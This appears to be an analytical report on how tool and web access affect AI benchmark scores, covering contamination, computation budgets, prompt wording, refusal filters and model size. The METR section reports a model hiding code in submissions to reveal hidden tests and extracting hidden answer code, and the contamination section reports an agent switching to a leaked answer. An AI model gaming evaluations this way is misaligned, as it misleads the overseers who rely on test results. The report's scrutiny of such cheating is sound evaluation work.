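A model can also call a relevant tool, read the result correctly and still give a worse answer. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate population statistics, such as the percentage of people from Germany who are extremely conscientious. In a small side experiment, they gave web search to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The models answered 25 questions from each of four data sets and could search up to five times per question.

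Models' estimates with search were better than their own unaided estimates in only 39.8% of matched comparisons, and the overall decline was statistically significant. Claude and Gemini 3 Pro became significantly worse, with median error rising by 140% for Claude and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 5.5 to 2.6, but this could easily be chance because there were only 32 matched questions.

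Hobor and colleagues conclude that search disrupts models that already have good internal knowledge and modestly helps the others, but their own figures fit this poorly. Search made Claude worse, yet Claude wasn't accurate without it. In the main experiment, at the same low reasoning effort and without search, its typical error was 79.6% of the true value, compared with 70.6% for GPT-5.2. However, the questions in the main and search experiments weren't exactly the same.

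A simpler explanation is that the answers weren't on the web. Hobor and colleagues calculated them from raw data and deliberately chose statistics that don't appear verbatim in published sources. A search would mostly find similar figures, perhaps for a different year or age group, and a model could easily use one of these instead of making a reasonable guess. In Kale's test, where the answers were easy to find, search mostly helped.

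If this explanation is right, how much a tool hurts depends on how well it suits the task. Search did worst on questions from a large US health survey, where it won 25% of comparisons. That survey's data are public, so a model that could download them and run code might calculate many of the answers exactly, though nobody tested this.

### Tools that duplicate the model's own ability

Sometimes using a tool makes no difference to the result. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, studied two open agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, which write Python code to crop, enlarge or measure images while they reason. In one example, an agent had to name the material of a glove in a photograph of street food. It wrote code that only reloaded and displayed the same photograph, then answered. A model without tools answered correctly on its first try.

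The researchers compared each agent with two alternatives: the same agent instructed not to write code, and a separate model trained on data from the same source but without tool calls. At least one alternative could also solve 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved with tools.

A problem counts as duplicated if either alternative solves it, so the side without tools gets two chances, one of them with a different model. But even two runs of the same agent would differ on some problems, so part of the remaining 6.8% may be noise.

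Comparing each agent with itself without tools is easier to interpret. Of the problems on which DeepEyesV2 called a tool, it solved 52.3% both with and without tools, 9.3% only with them, and 9.4% only without them. It failed on the other 29.0% either way. Thyme solved 4.5% only with tools and 4.0% only without them. The tools seem to have changed which problems the agents solved, with little effect on how many.

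Removing an agent's tools can lower its scores on some tasks and raise them on others, which an average can hide. Without tools, DeepEyesV2 fell from 41.5% to 33.1% on TreeBench, a test of understanding real-world scenes, and from 88.1% to 83.3% on questions about charts, but it improved from 37.8% to 43.1% on one set of maths problems.

Even the gain on charts may not come from the tool's output. When Guo and colleagues kept the agent's code but replaced the result with an empty placeholder, the agent still scored 87.1%. Writing code may help the agent organise its reasoning. An agent trained to write code may also do badly when told not to, in which case the score without tools understates what a model trained to work without them could do. In Bellam's placebo test, however, real tool output did matter for nearly every model.

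Zhang and colleagues found a similar overlap in arithmetic. Of the GSM8K problems that a model solved with a working calculator but not with placeholder results, it could also solve between 90% and 95% by plain reasoning. For GPT-4.1-mini on HotpotQA, where the tools mostly retrieve text, the share was only 56%.

Improvements to a harness can also fail to help. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), models revised their own programming harnesses. The revisions added almost nothing in Python, where the models already avoided the mistakes that the new rules were meant to prevent.

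### Can models learn to call tools selectively?

Many of these losses would disappear if models called tools only when they needed them. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompts can get models to do this. Their main test has 2,250 tasks at three levels of difficulty. The easy tasks include adding 20 and 20 and naming the capital of France. The hard ones include arithmetic with numbers in the trillions and questions about invented places, which no model can answer from memory. They tested six open models from the Qwen3 and Llama families, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

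By default, the models called tools about once or twice per task; Llama 3.3 70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks. Telling the models to use tools only if necessary barely changed this. Telling them that tools were expensive reduced calls by about half a call per task, but it also lowered accuracy by 8.4 points on average and by 11.1 on the hard tasks, because the models also skipped calls they needed.

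Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool saved some calls on easy tasks but still lowered accuracy on hard ones. It also severely hurt the Llama models' performance. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then never produced a valid call.

The models nevertheless had the information they needed to decide whether to use a tool. Sun and colleagues recorded each model's hidden state, the numbers it computes internally, as it read a task and before it wrote anything. They trained a simple classifier to predict from these numbers whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task that the model could solve without a tool and one that it couldn't, the classifier correctly identified which one needed the tool 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. The classifier may partly have learned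 to recognise tasks that look hard, but it was still right at least 83% of the time when comparing tasks of the same difficulty level.

The researchers used this prediction to begin the model's reply with a sentence saying that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. On average, tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy fell by 1.7 points, or 0.8 points on the hard tasks. On a separate benchmark for search agents, the method removed up to 56% of search calls without lowering accuracy.

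Selective calling is possible, but in the main test it reduced the number of calls without improving answers. Accuracy fell slightly even on easy tasks, which suggests that the extra calls there mostly wasted time and money. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have.

Training models to make fewer calls has had mixed results. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 6,000 examples and found no consistent reduction in calls. Zeng and colleagues had more success training ReTool-32B, an open model trained to use Python, to prefer correct solutions with few calls to correct solutions with many. Its calls on GSM8K fell from 2.5 to 0.5 per problem, and its accuracy rose from 87.3% to 94.2%. In another experiment, they subtracted a small penalty from the reward for each call. This cut calls by about two thirds in a 7-billion-parameter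 model and by slightly less in a 32-billion-parameter one, while average accuracy changed by about one percentage point. Both experiments used only Python on maths problems, so they don't show that the same training would work for search.

Formatting trouble, stopping too early and refusing to answer outside a tool's scope will probably become less common with better training. Some models already don't have these problems, and a short instruction or a small classifier reduced them in others. They may already be less common, since the newest models in these experiments on needless and harmful calls date from late 2025. Needless calls are less certain to disappear, because training that rewards only correct answers doesn't discourage them.

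Training helps less when access fails because of the task itself. Practice with search won't help a model find a statistic that nobody has published, although a better model might notice that the figure it found measures something else. A tool also can't raise accuracy on questions the model already answers correctly, although it may still be valuable on harder ones.

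## How far can reported gains be trusted?

A measured gain compares scores with and without tools, so anything else that affects the two scores differently distorts it. The best-known problem is that a model with web access can look up a benchmark's answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, this probably explains only a small part of the measured gain. Extra computation and the way testers score runs in which a model cheats can change a result much more.

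### Looking up the answers

Benchmark makers usually publish their questions and answers, and people copy them to study sites, forums and data repositories. A model that searches for the text of a question may therefore find it posted with the answer. This is called search-time contamination, and it usually makes search look more useful than it is, because most real questions don't have an answer key online.

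*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three search agents from Perplexity, an AI search company, on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The researchers logged every page the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if the address of any retrieved page contained both the benchmark's name and "huggingface", which refers to Hugging Face, a site where AI researchers share data. All three agents retrieved such a page for about 3.4% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% on SimpleQA and 2% to 4% on GPQA. In one log, an agent compared its own answer with the one in the data set and switched to the data set's answer.

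Contaminated questions might be easier than the others, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by roughly 15 points. These questions make up only 3.4% of the exam, so blocking the site lowers the overall score by about half a point (0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5). Search roughly tripled one agent's score on the exam, so leaks from this site explain very little of that gain.

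Leaked answers probably raise scores by more than was measured, because the check covered only Hugging Face. When Han and colleagues limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell. The drop could be due to losing access to leaked answers on other sites or to legitimate research published since. However, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

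Leaks are much more common on some older benchmarks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a web search for 513 questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. For 13.8% of the questions searched, the extracts from the top five results contained a substantial part of the question and the exact answer.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an open search agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six sets of medical questions. A second model judged whether the retrieved pages gave away the answers. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found leaked answers for 507 of 2,089 questions and got 95% of those right. Its overall score was 72.5% without search and 87.3% with it. If the agent would have got 72.5% of the leaked questions right without the leaks, they added about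 5.4 points, more than a third of the 14.8-point gain. This is probably an overestimate, because without the leaks the agent might still have found legitimate evidence for many of those questions.

Wang and colleagues' headline figure, that scores are inflated by up to 4%, deserves less weight. It appears to be the difference between two scores on a set of 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on the full set and 20.8% on the questions where no search had returned a suspicious web address. But the judge found a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions, so the leaks it detected can have added at most 2 points to the overall score.

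Leaked answers can inflate a score only slightly even when leaks are common. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions based on the US medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the whole gain from search was only 2 points.

However, the exam probably understates how much search helps with expert questions in general. Its organisers removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web, according to Scale AI's page for *Humanity's Last Exam*.

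### What blocklists and transcript checks miss

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes two defences for the version of the exam with tools. First, a blocklist stops the search and page-fetching tools from using any web address that contains one of more than 50 patterns. The list covers all of Hugging Face, several homework sites, individual research papers and a single Hacker News thread. Second, Claude Opus 4.8 reads every transcript and flags any run that seems to have retrieved an answer from a source about the exam. Anthropic regrades confirmed cases as incorrect.

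A blocklist only stops copies that someone has already found. For BrowseComp, Anthropic also blocks any page whose text contains the benchmark's name, but the blocklist it describes for the exam includes only addresses. Even a text filter would miss a copy that doesn't name the benchmark. Canary strings have a similar weakness. Benchmark makers add these unusual strings to their data so that developers can recognise it and leave it out of training, but Han and colleagues found that some people who re-uploaded the exam had removed the string.

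The transcript review could catch an unlisted copy, but a forum post that happens to contain an exam question may look like ordinary evidence. Model reviewers also make mistakes. On one set that people had checked by hand, Wang and colleagues' judge caught 83.3% of the leaked answers. (This is a rough figure, because the judge flagged only nine questions in that set.)

Neither defence deals with answers that a model memorised during training. The exam has been public since 2025, and Opus 5's training data run to May 2026. Memorised answers also raise the score without tools, which leaves less room for improvement and tends to make the gain look smaller. Regrading can also make the gain look smaller, because it counts a question as wrong even if the model could have solved it honestly.

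Limiting search to trusted sources prevents only some leaks. Valyu, a commercial agent that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the licensing exam questions but a 78% leak rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. A search tool is arguably meant to find the right article, so whether this counts as contamination depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Benchmarks can avoid much of the problem by using recent questions, as LiveNewsBench does, or a fixed collection of documents, as BrowseComp-Plus does.

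### Cheating inside the environment

A model that can run commands may also be able to get answers from the software that runs the test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR gives the model software tasks of varying length, fits a curve of success rate against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

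METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores these runs.

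| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

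METR considers none of the three estimates robust. The highest is far beyond the range its tasks can reliably measure. Discarding the cheating runs leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper limit of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

The standard method gives the most plausible figure, but it treats the model as unable to do any task on which METR caught it cheating, although the model might have succeeded honestly. It also counts any cheating that METR missed as a success. METR believes that the prompt and the wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat, so a different set-up could give a different horizon for the same model.

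All three estimates are for a model with access. A model that can only write text can't cheat by opening the test's files, so such cheating affects only the score with access. Undetected cheating therefore inflates the measured gain, while counting every detected case as a failure may understate it. The best remedy is to keep the hidden tests and answers on a machine that the model can't reach. Where that fails, testers can report all three estimates, as METR did.

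### Extra computation

Keeping the tools fixed and changing only the amount of computation is one way to see how much the larger budgets of runs with tools could matter.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 at different levels of reasoning effort on FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult command-line tasks. The model scored 25% at low effort, 39% at high effort and 44.4% at extra-high effort, so more computation added 19.4 points without any new tools. On ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden tests after one session and 93% after five. Each session had a fresh allowance of up to a million tokens.

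These figures come from different tasks, so they can't be subtracted from the gains on Humanity's Last Exam. But 19.4 points is more than twice the 7.9 points that Claude Mythos Preview gained on that exam from tools and a much larger context combined.

Scores on the exam give a rough idea of how much of a reported gain from tools may come from extra computation. Wang and colleagues cite 25.4% for xAI's Grok 4 without tools, 38.6% with web access and 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model on each question. Crediting tools with the full 19-point difference between the first and last scores would overstate their effect, because 5.8 of those points, about 30%, came from switching to Heavy after web access was already in place. The other 13.2 may also come partly from extra computation.

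For Opus 5, Anthropic capped runs at a million tokens both with and without tools, and didn't condense old context. This makes the comparison much fairer than the one for Mythos Preview. However, the runs may still use different numbers of tokens, because a model without tools may stop long before the limit.

A better approach is to publish how the score changes with computation, both with and without tools. Anthropic's charts for Opus 5 come close, showing accuracy against cost per task at several effort levels in both conditions. Readers can then compare the two at the same cost.

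### Prompt wording

The wording of a prompt can affect whether a model calls its tools at all. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested six open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on questions about molecules, graphs, music, financial tables and mathematics. They gave each question in five wordings, none of which mentioned tools.

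For every pair of models, a and b, they calculated the difference in accuracy under each wording w:

D(w) = accuracy of a under w − accuracy of b under w.

The pair's spread is the largest value of D minus the smallest. For example, if one model leads by 12 points under one wording and trails by 5 under another, the spread is 17 points.

On the molecule questions, the median spread across wordings was 17 points when the models could choose whether to call a chemistry tool, but 2 points when the prompt already included the tool's result. The models could use the information reliably under any wording, but some wordings made them less likely to request it.

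When a model did call a tool on these questions, it was right 97% to 100% of the time. Its overall accuracy therefore depended mostly on how often it called:

accuracy = a₀ + c(a₁ − a₀),

where c is the share of runs with a call, and a₁ and a₀ are the accuracies of runs with and without one. For Qwen3-8B, c varied by 43 percentage points between wordings. If a₁ were 98% and a₀ were 50%, that alone would move its accuracy by about 21 points.

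A change of wording can reverse the ranking of two models. On the molecule questions with tools, one model in 4 of the 15 pairs led the other by more than 5 points under one wording and trailed it by more than 5 under another. No pair reversed like this when the models reasoned without tools. However, choosing a model based on a single wording lost an average of only 3 points on the music questions and less than 1 point elsewhere.

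The study measures differences between models, but prompt wording also affects the measured gain for a single model, because a prompt that discourages tool calls makes tools look less useful. In the molecule, graph and music questions, asking for only the answer reduced calls the most. Llama 3.1 8B called a tool in nearly every run under one wording of the graph questions and in fewer than a third of runs under another.

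I expect a smaller effect in most tests of leading models. In the main experiment, models wrote their tool calls as plain text. When three of them used their built-in calling format instead, they called a tool every time on the molecule questions, and the extra sensitivity to wording was no longer detectable. But the built-in format isn't a complete fix, because Qwen3-8B's call rate on mathematics still ranged from 24% to 84% with it. Testers can check for the problem by using several wordings and reporting how often the model calls its tools under each.

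### Refusals and substitute models

Some developers use filters to block requests on dangerous subjects before they reach the model, so a benchmark score depends partly on the filter. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how this affected tests of Claude Fable 5, whose filters screened for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests instead. Through the API, flagged requests failed unless the tester had chosen to retry them with Opus.

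On a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% when Opus answered the refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Counting refusals as failures moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. On the overall Vals Index, it changed the score by only 0.22 points, because few of the tasks triggered a filter.

Neither score measures what Fable can do unaided. The first mixes two models, and the second counts questions Fable never saw as wrong answers. Leaving out the refused questions would change the set of tasks, much as discarding cheating runs did for METR. Which score is most useful depends on the purpose. A buyer needs to know how well the filtered product performs, while someone studying the effect of tools needs to know how often each model answered.

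The filter distorts the gain if it stops more runs in one condition than in the other. This is plausible because a run with tools sends many requests, and any of them can trigger the filter. On FrontierBench, Fable's filters flagged 42% of requests, across 26% of runs, and Opus 4.8 took over. Suppose a model would score 80% without tools and 90% with them, but the filter stops a tenth of the runs with tools and none of the others. If those runs count as failures, the score with tools falls to about 81%, and the gain shrinks from 10 points to about 1.

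### What a trustworthy comparison would publish

Most published comparisons of leading models with and without tools come from the models' developers, although Artificial Analysis's no-search baseline is an exception. Developers know how to get the best from their own models, so their scores can be higher than independent ones even when reported honestly. For example, Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher in its own test on ArXivMath, a set of research-level maths problems, than on the independent leaderboard. Subtracting a leaderboard's score without tools from a developer's score with tools may therefore overstate the gain.

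Small samples can also mislead. Opus 5 scored 90.8% on ArXivMath without tools and 91.3% with them. The test had 49 problems with four attempts at each, so the difference is one attempt out of 196.

Outside testers aren't always fully independent either. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its report. METR says that this review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information.

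A comparison that others could rely on would publish:

- scores for the same model in the same harness with and without access, with the number of attempts and the uncertainty;
- the tokens, turns and cost used in each condition, and scores at several budgets;
- the exact prompts, results under several wordings, and how often the model called each tool;
- the blocked sites, the method for detecting leaked answers, and the number of questions affected;
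- the number of cheating runs, and the score under each way of treating them;
- the refusal rate in each condition, which model answered instead, and the score with refusals counted as failures;
- the full transcripts, so that others can check all of this.

The last item conflicts with keeping the answers off the web. Han and colleagues, who released their own logs, warn that published search logs can spread benchmark data further. For tests that need to stay secret, giving the transcripts to outside auditors is probably safer than publishing them.

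## Do stronger models gain more or less from access?

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes without tools, which leaves fewer for tools to correct, but it may also use the tools better. If a model completes a share m of tasks without access, and access removes a share s of its failures, the gain is (1 − m)s. If a new model raises m from 50% to 75%, the failure rate without access halves, so s has to double to keep the gain the same.

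On access-required tasks, m is always zero, so the gain grows whenever models get better at the tasks and raise s. On access-optional tasks, the gain can grow or shrink as models get stronger, and the measured trends differ between benchmarks.

### Exam questions

Comparisons between models from one developer are the most reliable, because the developer is likely to test them in similar ways. The table gives scores for four Anthropic models on Humanity's Last Exam, ordered by score without tools.

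| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | +8.1 | 16 | 1.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3 | 64.7 | +8.4 | 19 | 1.42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.5 | 63.9 | +7.4 | 17 | 1.36 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | +7.9 | 18 | 1.39 |

The scores for Mythos Preview come from the third-party summary cited earlier, and the rest come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5. None of the three measures rises or falls steadily as the score without tools increases. The largest and smallest gains differ by one percentage point, or 25 of the exam's 2,500 questions.

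This is a weak test because the models are close in strength. If tools removed 17% of every model's errors, the gain would fall from 8.5 points for Opus 4.8 to 7.4 for Fable 5. The gains for Opus 5 and Fable 5 differ by about that much, even though the two models are almost equal without tools. The table therefore can't show whether the gain stays constant or shrinks slowly as models get stronger.

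Including older models would widen the range, but Anthropic has changed its test set-up over time. It tested Opus 4.5 on the exam with either reasoning or tools, but not both, so the difference between those scores doesn't isolate the effect of tools. Opus 4.6 had both and scored 53.0%, but Anthropic let it condense old context and use up to 3 million tokens, three times the limit for Opus 5.

Comparisons across developers are even less reliable. In results cited earlier, GPT-5 and Grok 4 scored almost the same without tools, but search added 5.9 points for GPT-5 and 13.2 for Grok 4. That 7.3-point difference is larger than any in the table above, and it must come from how well each model used search or from how the testers ran it.

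### Charts, figures and documents

The trend is clearer for questions about images, at least for one pair of models. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 with and without a tool that lets the model crop an image to examine part of it separately. The models could reason at length in both conditions. The benchmarks were FigQA (figures in biology papers), CharXiv (charts in scientific papers) and MMMU-Pro (college-level questions in many subjects).

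| Benchmark and model | Without tool (%) | With cropping (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigQA, Opus 4.5 | 56.6 | 69.4 | +12.8 | 29 | 1.74 |
| FigQA, Opus 4.6 | 58.0 | 78.3 | +20.3 | 48 | 2.61 |
| CharXiv, Opus 4.5 | 65.7 | 68.7 | +3.0 | 9 | 1.15 |
| CharXiv, Opus 4.6 | 68.5 | 77.4 | +8.9 | 28 | 1.57 |
| MMMU-Pro, Sonnet 4.5 | 63.4 | 68.9 | +5.5 | 15 | 1.28 |
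| MMMU-Pro, Opus 4.5 | 70.6 | 73.9 | +3.3 | 11 | 1.18 |
| MMMU-Pro, Opus 4.6 | 73.9 | 77.3 | +3.4 | 13 | 1.20 |

On FigQA, the newer model scored only 1.4 points higher than the older one without the tool but 8.9 points higher with it, passing the human experts' score of 77%. Perhaps neither model could see enough detail in the full image, so better reasoning helped only after cropping made the details legible. On MMMU-Pro, the weakest of the three models gained the most, and the two Opus models gained almost the same amount as each other.

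In its November 2025 system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that a cropping tool and a reasoning allowance together raised FigQA scores by 11.4 points for Sonnet 4.5 and 14.3 for Opus 4.5, with a smaller gain for the older Opus 4.1. It concluded that stronger models were better at "further reasoning and analysis with tools." But the comparison added the tool and the reasoning at the same time, so it couldn't show which of them mattered.

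In the February results, Opus 4.5 scored 54.9% with neither reasoning nor cropping, 56.6% with reasoning alone, and just over 69% with both. Reasoning alone added less than 2 of the roughly 14 points, so cropping probably accounted for most of the gain.

Newer benchmarks, on which models get more powerful tools, show a different trend. Chartography has questions about 100 specialised types of chart, such as wind roses and survival curves. GDP.pdf has 100 professional tasks based on long documents, and an answer's score is the share of an expert's criteria it meets. For both, Anthropic gave the models the cropping tool and a sandbox containing the file, where they could write and run code. The models include Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

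| Benchmark and model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography, Opus 4.8 | 17.0 | 75.0 | +58.0 | 70 | 14.6 |
| Chartography, Opus 5 | 29.6 | 83.0 | +53.4 | 76 | 11.6 |
| Chartography, Mythos 5 | 36.0 | 85.2 | +49.2 | 77 | 10.2 |
| GDP.pdf, Opus 4.8 | 77.5 | 84.8 | +7.3 | 32 | 1.62 |
| GDP.pdf, Mythos 5 | 81.8 | 87.3 | +5.5 | 30 | 1.53 |
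| GDP.pdf, Opus 5 | 83.4 | 85.5 | +2.1 | 13 | 1.17 |

On both benchmarks, the models that did better without tools gained fewer points from them. Part of the gain on GDP.pdf may come from access to whole documents rather than skill at using tools. In the runs without tools, Anthropic truncated documents that were too large to send in one request, whereas the sandbox contained the full file.

The gains from tools on Chartography are very large for a task that models can attempt without them. Opus 5 scored much higher with tools than with thinking alone, at the same or lower cost. Letting the model think for longer would therefore recover little of the performance lost by restricting tools.

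Two models that score about the same without tools can also gain very different amounts from them. In one part of the BenchCAD benchmark, a model sees pictures of a machine part and writes a program that rebuilds it in 3D. The score is the volume that the original and the reconstruction share, divided by the volume they cover together, so a perfect copy scores 1. Without tools, Opus 5 scored 0.366 and Mythos 5 scored 0.378. With tools, Opus 5 rose to 0.821 and Mythos 5 only to 0.678. Opus 4.8, which was weaker without tools, rose from 0.277 to 0.521. Anthropic attributes gains on this test to tools that let a model inspect its own intermediate results, which Opus 5 apparently does better than Mythos 5.

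Which of two models is stronger can depend on whether they are tested with tools. Developers increasingly train models to work with tools, and that training can raise a model's score with tools while hardly changing its score without them.

### Code search at nine model sizes

Developers' models differ in training data, methods and age as well as size. Bellam's code-search experiment avoids most of this by comparing models within one family. It covers six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three of Google's Gemma 4 models, all in the same harness. (A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

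Bellam also pre-registered the study, which means fixing the hypotheses, statistical tests and criteria for success in advance, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. Bellam froze the design in dated public files before the main runs and formally registered the study in November 2026, after the runs had finished but before reading their results.

Each model worked on 500 reports of software problems and submitted a ranked list of functions to change. A run succeeded if the first ten entries included every function the accepted fix changed. The basic tools were text search, file reading and folder listing, and the full set added the search by meaning and the code map. The table's last column uses a looser criterion, whether the model's first five files included all the right ones.

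| Model | Basic tools (%) | All tools (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed (%) | Odds ratio | Gain in finding files (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.3 | 7.2 | +5.8 | 6 | 5.9 | +15.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8.9 | 16.6 | +7.7 | 8 | 2.0 | +17.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 11.4 | 21.4 | +10.1 | 11 | 2.1 | +18.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.7 | 22.5 | +6.8 | 8 | 1.6 | +12.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 28.2 | 35.4 | +7.3 | 10 | 1.4 | +4.4 |
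| Qwen3 32B | 28.9 | 31.4 | +2.6 | 4 | 1.1 | +2.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 14.6 | 22.6 | +8.1 | 9 | 1.7 | +7.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 18.8 | 25.4 | +6.6 | 8 | 1.5 | +4.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 21.6 | 22.7 | +1.2 | 2 | 1.1 | +3.3 |

The two Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters gained on average 6.3 points more than the one with 32 billion (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 8.9). This matched the registered prediction that the smaller models would gain more. The 32B model's own gain narrowly failed the registered test of whether it differed from zero.

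The Gemma models show the same pattern, but less convincingly. The 12B model submitted no answer in 55% of its runs, usually because it reached the limit of 30 steps. Doubling the limit barely helped, because the model then kept exploring until its context was full.

When the extra tools returned random code as a placebo, most models did about as well as with the basic tools alone. Two small models did worse, Qwen3 1.7B by 2.0 points and Gemma 4 E2B by 4.4, apparently because the random results misled them. Search by meaning accounted for most of the real tools' benefit, and adding the code map made no measurable difference for most model sizes.

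Part of the gain for the small Qwen models comes from the formatting problem described earlier. Among runs with at least one valid entry, the gain shrinks to between 2 and 3 points for models up to 8B, and the 14B model gains the most, at 5.2 points. That comparison has a selection problem, because the tools affect which runs contain a valid entry. The file criterion avoids this problem because naming a file requires no special format, and by that criterion the gain falls steeply for models above 4B.

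Most runs had the models' thinking mode switched off. Turning it on also reduced the gain from the extra tools, from 10.1 to 5.2 points at 4B and from 7.3 to 4.8 at 14B.

Vendors sometimes promote search tools as a way for a small, cheap model to do the work of a large one. Bellam registered a claim of this kind, that the 4B model with all the tools would be at most 5 points worse than the 32B model with only the basic ones. Over 1,250 tasks, the 4B model was 4.6 points behind, but the uncertainty allowed for a deficit of up to 6.0 points, so this claim failed too. The gap also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, so Bellam makes no claim either way.

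### Seeing the answer and using it

A search tool helps only if it shows the model the right code and the model then submits that code. Bellam measured these two steps separately, and model size affects them in opposite ways.

For the first step, Bellam counted the runs in which the tools displayed every function that needed changing. With the basic tools, this happened in 27% of the 1.7B model's runs, 37% of the 4B model's and 63% of the 32B model's. The extra tools raised these shares by about 23 percentage points for each of the two smaller models but by only 5 for the 32B model, which already found most of the code by searching for text.

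To test the second step, Bellam had the harness run a text search before the model's first turn. The search returned ten lines, which included the definitions of up to three of the right functions among random ones. In a control condition, all ten lines were random. Showing the right functions raised the success rate by 6.9 points at 1.7B, 16.4 at 4B and 21.4 at 32B. Bellam calculates a conversion rate by dividing each gain by how often the model would otherwise have missed the code. The rates were 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40, respectively.

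Large models therefore gained little from the extra tools, even though they made better use of the information they received. Multiplying the extra share of runs that displayed the answer by the conversion rate predicts gains of about 2.1 points at 1.7B, 5.6 at 4B and 2.1 at 32B. The measured gains were 7.7, 10.1 and 2.6, so the calculation correctly predicts the largest gain for the 4B model but badly underestimates the gains for both small models. Perhaps the small models can more easily use a result that answers their own query than a line from a search they didn't request.

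Bellam also examined at what stage small models fail, by copying internal values between runs that differed only in whether the right line was visible. At every Qwen size tested, the information reached the point where the model chose its answer, but the 1.7B model was worse at recognising it as the answer. With the right line visible, the 1.7B model preferred the correct location to a decoy on 72% of tasks, compared with 93% at 4B and 99.6% at 32B.

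How much more small models gain from extra tools depends on what the large model can do with the basic ones. Bellam repeated the test in a harness where models explored the code through a restricted command line. The extra tools added 12.8 points at 4B and 10.2 at 32B, so the 32B model gained almost four times as much as in the main harness. Without the extra tools, the command line showed the 32B model the right code less than half as often as the main harness's text search did, so the extra tools had more to add. Restricting tools can therefore lower a strong model's score very little if it still has a good alternative, but much more if it doesn't.

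The extra tools added 11.4 points for the 4B model and only 0.7 for the 32B model on 300 tasks that programmers created after all the models were released, so memorised solutions don't explain the difference between sizes in the main harness. But all of these models are far weaker than today's leading ones, and finding a function is only part of fixing a bug. In a small follow-up, the 32B model fixed only 2 of 100 problems even when it was given the right files.

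Even among stronger models, the gain from access seems to depend on how well a model can use it. On BrowseComp's multi-step search questions, Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 benefited from a larger token budget, while the older Sonnet 4.5 didn't. Anthropic also gave three models a tool for storing notes outside their context while they searched the fixed collection in BrowseComp-Plus. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points for Haiku 4.5 (the smallest model), 6.9 for Sonnet 4.5 and 5.3 for Opus 4.5. These are single runs, but they suggest that a model needs some minimum skill to benefit much from such a tool.

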